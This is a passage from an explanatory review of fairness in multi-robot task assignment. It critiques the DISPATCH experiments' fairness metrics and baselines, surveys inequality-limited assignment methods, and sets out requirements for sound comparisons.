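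Liu and colleagues also measured regret, which is how far a version's Eisenberg–Gale score falls below the best possible score. The learned version's regret was 0.08 with three robots, 3.99 with seven and 9.88 with fifteen. Its regret per task rose from 0.03 with three robots to 0.57 with seven, but only to 0.66 with fifteen, so most of the increase in total regret after seven robots comes from adding up more tasks.

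Another reason trends across team sizes are hard to interpret is that the larger teams were more crowded. Liu and colleagues enlarged the map for bigger teams to keep the density constant, but by the sizes they give, the number of robots per unit of area tripled, from 0.48 to 1.46.

To choose which k robots should take the k tasks, the online version solves a separate problem for every possible group of k robots, or 5,005 problems for fifteen robots and six tasks. Liu and colleagues identify this as the main limit on team size. The separate problems are unnecessary, because a single run of the Hungarian method on the weighted logarithms, with dummy tasks for the robots left over, finds the best group and its assignment together.

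### Objective and information

The Hungarian baseline took longer partly because total preference is a poor guide to completion time. In these simulations, a robot's working time on a task is the task's workload divided by the robot's preference number for it. If every task in the running example is 10 units of work, the agents need 1, 1.1 and 10 units of time under A1 B2 C3, so the team finishes after 10. Under A1 B3 C2, they need 1, 2.5 and 2, so the team finishes after 2.5. Logarithms penalise very low preferences heavily, which helps to avoid such delays. A designer who mainly wants to finish early would do better to compute each pair's travel and working time and solve the bottleneck assignment problem.

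The Hungarian baseline used only preferences, while the Eisenberg–Gale rule also used distances and weights. The fairness measures divide by the weights, so a rule that doesn't use the weights is at a disadvantage whatever its objective.

Suppose one robot has a preference of 4 for both tasks and another has 2 for both, and the tasks have weights of 2 and 1. Both assignments have a total preference of 6, so the Hungarian baseline may return either. The Eisenberg–Gale rule gives the heavier task to the first robot. The ratios of preference to weight are 4/2 = 2 and 2/1 = 2, and Jain's index is 1. In the opposite assignment, the ratios are 4 and 1, and the index is 0.74. But if we multiply the preferences by the weights before adding them, the totals are 10 and 8, and the utilitarian rule also chooses the assignment with equal ratios. The difference in fairness in this example therefore comes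 entirely from the weights, not the logarithm.

The weights may have affected the completion times too. Liu and colleagues use the same symbol for a task's weight and its initial workload. If these were the same number in the simulations, the weights in the Eisenberg–Gale rule also indicated which tasks would take longest.

Distance probably mattered less. On the largest map, the discount for distance lowers a preference by at most 13 percent along a straight line, so it would mostly matter when assignments are otherwise close. This fits the results, in which the Eisenberg–Gale rule saved almost no distance compared with the Hungarian baseline.

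The distances for the min-max baseline are harder to explain. Two random points in a square are on average about 0.52 times its side apart, so pairing fifteen robots and tasks at random on that map would give a total distance of about 25.0. All three centralised rules come within 2 percent of this figure. This is expected of the Hungarian baseline, which ignores distance. But the min-max rule uses only distance, and because it excludes every pair farther apart than the lowest workable maximum, it should normally shorten the total too. Either the baseline didn't work as described or something in the simulation, such as detours around walls, cancelled its advantage, so its results are weak evidence about the min-max rule.

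A further experiment suggests that the choice of rule explains only part of the learned robots' higher fairness. For a team of seven, Liu and colleagues removed the Eisenberg–Gale guidance and instead rewarded the team for having some robot near every task. Jain's index fell only from 0.755 to 0.737, so the robots kept 84 percent of their lead over the centralised Hungarian baseline (0.64). Much of that lead may come from two things the robots kept, their ability to observe preferences and weights and their bonus for finishing tasks.

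### Jain's index and the coefficient of variation

For a single outcome, Jain's index and 1/CV can each be calculated from the other, although Liu and colleagues regard the agreement between these two fairness measures as robust evidence. If the ratios have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of their squares is μ² + σ², so Jain's index is μ²/(μ² + σ²), which equals 1/(1 + CV²). Bhadoriya, Deka and Sundar (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *A Family of Convex Models to Achieve Fairness through Dispersion Control*. An assignment that scores higher than another on Jain's index therefore also scores higher on 1/CV.

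The two measures can still rank rules differently when averaged over many runs. For three robots, 1/CV is higher for the Hungarian baseline (3.39 against 3.14), while Jain's index is higher for the Eisenberg–Gale rule (0.83 against 0.81). Liu and colleagues attribute this exception to the greater variance in small teams. Because 1/CV has no upper limit, a few runs in which the robots fare almost equally can also dominate its average. Suppose one rule scores 0.5 and 0.99 on Jain's index in two runs, and another scores 0.8 in both. The second rule has the higher average on Jain's index, 0.8 against 0.745, but the first has the higher average on 1/CV, about 5.5 (from 1 and 9.95) against 2.

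Percentage gains in fairness also depend on the measure. If we convert Aloor and colleagues' medians to Jain's index, the average gain falls from 21 percent to 14 percent for the same robot trips.

Both measures depend only on the relative sizes of the agents' values, so halving every value leaves them unchanged. An assignment can also score higher than another even though it is worse for some agents and better for none. In the running example, A2 B3 C1 gives the agents 6, 4 and 2, and its Jain's index is 0.857. A1 B3 C2 gives them 10, 4 and 5, but its index is 0.853.

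It also matters whose outcomes the index compares. Liu and colleagues compared the service that tasks received, which is appropriate if people are waiting at those tasks. They list fairness between robots as future work, and their results don't show whether some robots drove much further or used much more battery than others.

### The warehouse test

Liu and colleagues also tested the three centralised rules in Webots, a robot simulator, with five different robots in a warehouse. The tasks were at a stack of pallets, a gas canister, a conveyor, a cabinet and a cardboard box. A planner computed the shortest collision-free path from every robot to every task.

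| Rule | Completion time | Distance | 1/CV | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg–Gale | 54.53 | 36.82 | 1.710 | 0.745 |
| Hungarian | 51.78 | 34.27 | 1.259 | 0.613 |
| Min-max | 70.85 | 36.86 | 1.438 | 0.674 |

Here the Hungarian baseline finished first, 5 percent sooner than the Eisenberg–Gale rule, and its robots drove 7 percent less, but it had the lowest fairness scores. The fairness results agree with the earlier simulations, but in those the Hungarian baseline took about twice as long with seven or more robots.

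Errors in the write-up affect how we read this test. Liu and colleagues credit the min-max rule with the shortest distance and print its 36.86 in bold, but that is the longest of the three. Their text and a figure caption also disagree about which robots took three of the five tasks. In the caption, the robot with a dexterous arm handles the gas canister, as its skills suggest, but in the text it goes to the cardboard box.

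In all three rows, Jain's index agrees to three decimals with the value computed from 1/CV. We would expect this from a single run of each rule, whereas the simulation averages deviate from the formula. One run in one warehouse can illustrate a trade-off but can't show how often it occurs.

### Limiting inequality while minimising the total cost

Other researchers still optimize the total but limit how unequal the outcome may be. This makes the price of fairness easy to measure, because the solutions with and without the limit use the same numbers and their totals can be compared directly.

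Bhadoriya and colleagues control the limit with a parameter ε between 0 (no limit) and 1 (perfect equality). In the simplest version, Jain's index for n agents must be at least (1 + ε(√n − 1))²/n. With the values in the running example, A1 B2 C3 remains the best allowed assignment until ε reaches about 0.66. A1 B3 C2 is then the best until about 0.82, and A3 B1 C2 after that. A planner can raise ε step by step and see how much each step worsens the total.

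A minimum Jain's index can still select an assignment that is worse for some agents and better for none. If A3 B1 C2 were impossible and the planner required an index of at least 0.855, the planner would choose A2 B3 C1, with a total of 12, because A1 B3 C2 falls just short of that minimum.

Bhadoriya and colleagues tested the method on 50 random problems in which 5 agents share 250 tasks. As with the several-item problems described earlier, the best total is trivial to find, but limiting inequality makes the problem NP-hard. The agents' working times became more equal as ε rose, with little further gain beyond about 0.7. Perfect equality was impossible in all 50 problems, but ε = 0.99 was always possible. These results apply to sharing out large workloads and don't measure the price of fairness for one-to-one assignments.

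J and colleagues limit the gap between agents that pass through a series of stages, such as products moving between workstations. To find the lowest total cost, they run the Hungarian algorithm separately on each step from one stage to the next. This works because every workstation receives exactly one agent, so any pairing at one step can be combined with any pairing at the next.

For two agents, their algorithm follows the lowest-cost routes until about half of the cost gap has built up, then swaps the remaining routes, so the gaps before and after the swap nearly cancel. Let M be the highest cost of any single step. The halfway point can fall within a step, which leaves an imbalance of at most M, and the costs of the two crossing steps can differ by at most another M, so the final gap is at most 2M. The crossing adds at most 2M to the total cost. The algorithm swaps routes only when the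 gap, and therefore the total, is already above 2M, so the total cost less than doubles.

For larger teams, the algorithm repeatedly applies this exchange to the agents with the highest and lowest costs. J and colleagues compared it with an integer program that finds the lowest total cost with a gap of at most 2M. With 20 agents and 40 stages, the algorithm took about 0.02 seconds and the integer program about 6,000. The comparison is well designed because it holds the fairness requirement fixed and measures the cost of meeting it. But the researchers discarded every random network in which the lowest-cost solution already had a gap of 2M or less, so their tests can't show how often the lowest-cost solution is unfair.

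They also prove that finding the smallest gap is NP-hard. Their proof uses problems in which every solution has the same total cost, so planning over several stages is hard even for a planner who uses fairness only to break ties. In a single round, the planner can instead apply the max-min rule to the tight pairs.

Agents with different owners can leave, which adds another condition. *How to Fairly and Efficiently Assign Tasks in Individually Rational Agents’ Coalitions?* (2024) concerns agents that join a coalition only if they get at least as much as they would outside it. If C could get 2 by working alone, it would refuse A1 B2 C3, which gives it 1. This condition applies to each agent-task pair separately, so the planner can forbid C3 and run the Hungarian method again, which gives A1 B3 C2.

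An envy limit, such as a maximum distance between any agent's value and the team's average, can't be enforced by checking each agent-task pair separately, because the average depends on the whole assignment. In the running example, A1 B3 C2 has the highest total of the assignments that meet a limit of 4 points, and A3 B1 C2 has the highest total under a limit of 2 points. The Nash rule needs no such limit, but a designer who works with costs must first convert them into benefits. Minimising the product of the costs would favour inequality, since costs of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, while costs of 5 and 5 have a product of 25.

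### The Hungarian optimum as a yardstick

Researchers can also use the highest total, or the lowest total cost, to measure how well a team coordinates without a central computer. In *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms*, Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva (2026) simulated underwater vehicles that spread out over survey sites. Each vehicle keeps a score for every site, which falls with distance and when other vehicles within communication range favour the same site. Each vehicle moves towards the site it scores highest. If the other vehicles' preferences lower the scores enough, each vehicle ends up at a different site.

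Thota and colleagues measured the total straight-line distance from the vehicles' starting points to their final sites and compared it with the Hungarian optimum. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. Most runs reached the optimum or came close, though the average gap tended to grow when the same area contained more sites. They then ran three trials in a more realistic simulator, with ten vehicles, a communication range of 3.5 km and one message every 30 seconds. Every vehicle reached its own site in all three trials, and the total distances were between 4.5 and 16 percent above the optimum.

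The researchers wanted to measure how much difference it made that the vehicles, unlike the Hungarian method, didn't have every position at once. Both results use the same distances and the optimum is exact, so the gap between them is the amount by which the vehicles' distance exceeded the minimum. The gap doesn't include detours because the researchers counted only the straight line from start to finish.

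The study does not measure fairness, though one of its simulations shows why fairness would matter. One site no longer needed a vehicle, a distant site needed a second one, and penalties on overcrowded sites guided the change. When the penalties adjusted quickly, one vehicle did all the extra travelling, but when they adjusted slowly, each vehicle moved a short way and displaced the next. The total movement was the same in both cases, so comparing totals would miss this difference, which could determine whether one vehicle's battery runs out.

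### What a sound comparison needs

The first requirement is that each rule has the same inputs. The labels "Hungarian" and "Eisenberg–Gale" make this easy to overlook, because one names an algorithm and the other an objective. The Hungarian method can solve the one-to-one Eisenberg–Gale rule as well, so a researcher can run the same solver on four tables:

| Objective | Preferences only | Preferences, distances and weights |
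|---|---|---|
| Sum | Liu and colleagues' Hungarian baseline | not tested |
| Sum of logarithms | not tested | Liu and colleagues' Eisenberg–Gale rule |

Comparing the two entries in a column measures the effect of the objective, and comparing the two entries in a row measures the effect of the information. The DISPATCH experiments compare only opposite corners of the table, so their results combine the two effects.

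Researchers should also report the total that the baseline maximises. Liu and colleagues give times and distances but not total preference, so readers can't calculate the price of fairness from their tables. If the rules use distances and weights, researchers should report the weighted total too.

Comparisons should report the value of the worst-off agent or task alongside the total, because a measure of spread can improve when everyone does worse. The DECAF study reported both a total and the worst-off agent's payoff, so we know that its fairer policies helped the agents who had received nothing. As with lotteries, comparisons should take the lowest value in each run and average those values, rather than average each agent's value over the runs and take the lowest.

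Researchers who claim that one rule is fairer need to state who or what they are comparing, what quantity they use, and whether they divide it by anything. Aloor and colleagues compared robots by distance travelled, and Liu and colleagues compared tasks by benefit per unit of weight. A team could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example if one robot drives across the whole map so that every task gets equally good service.
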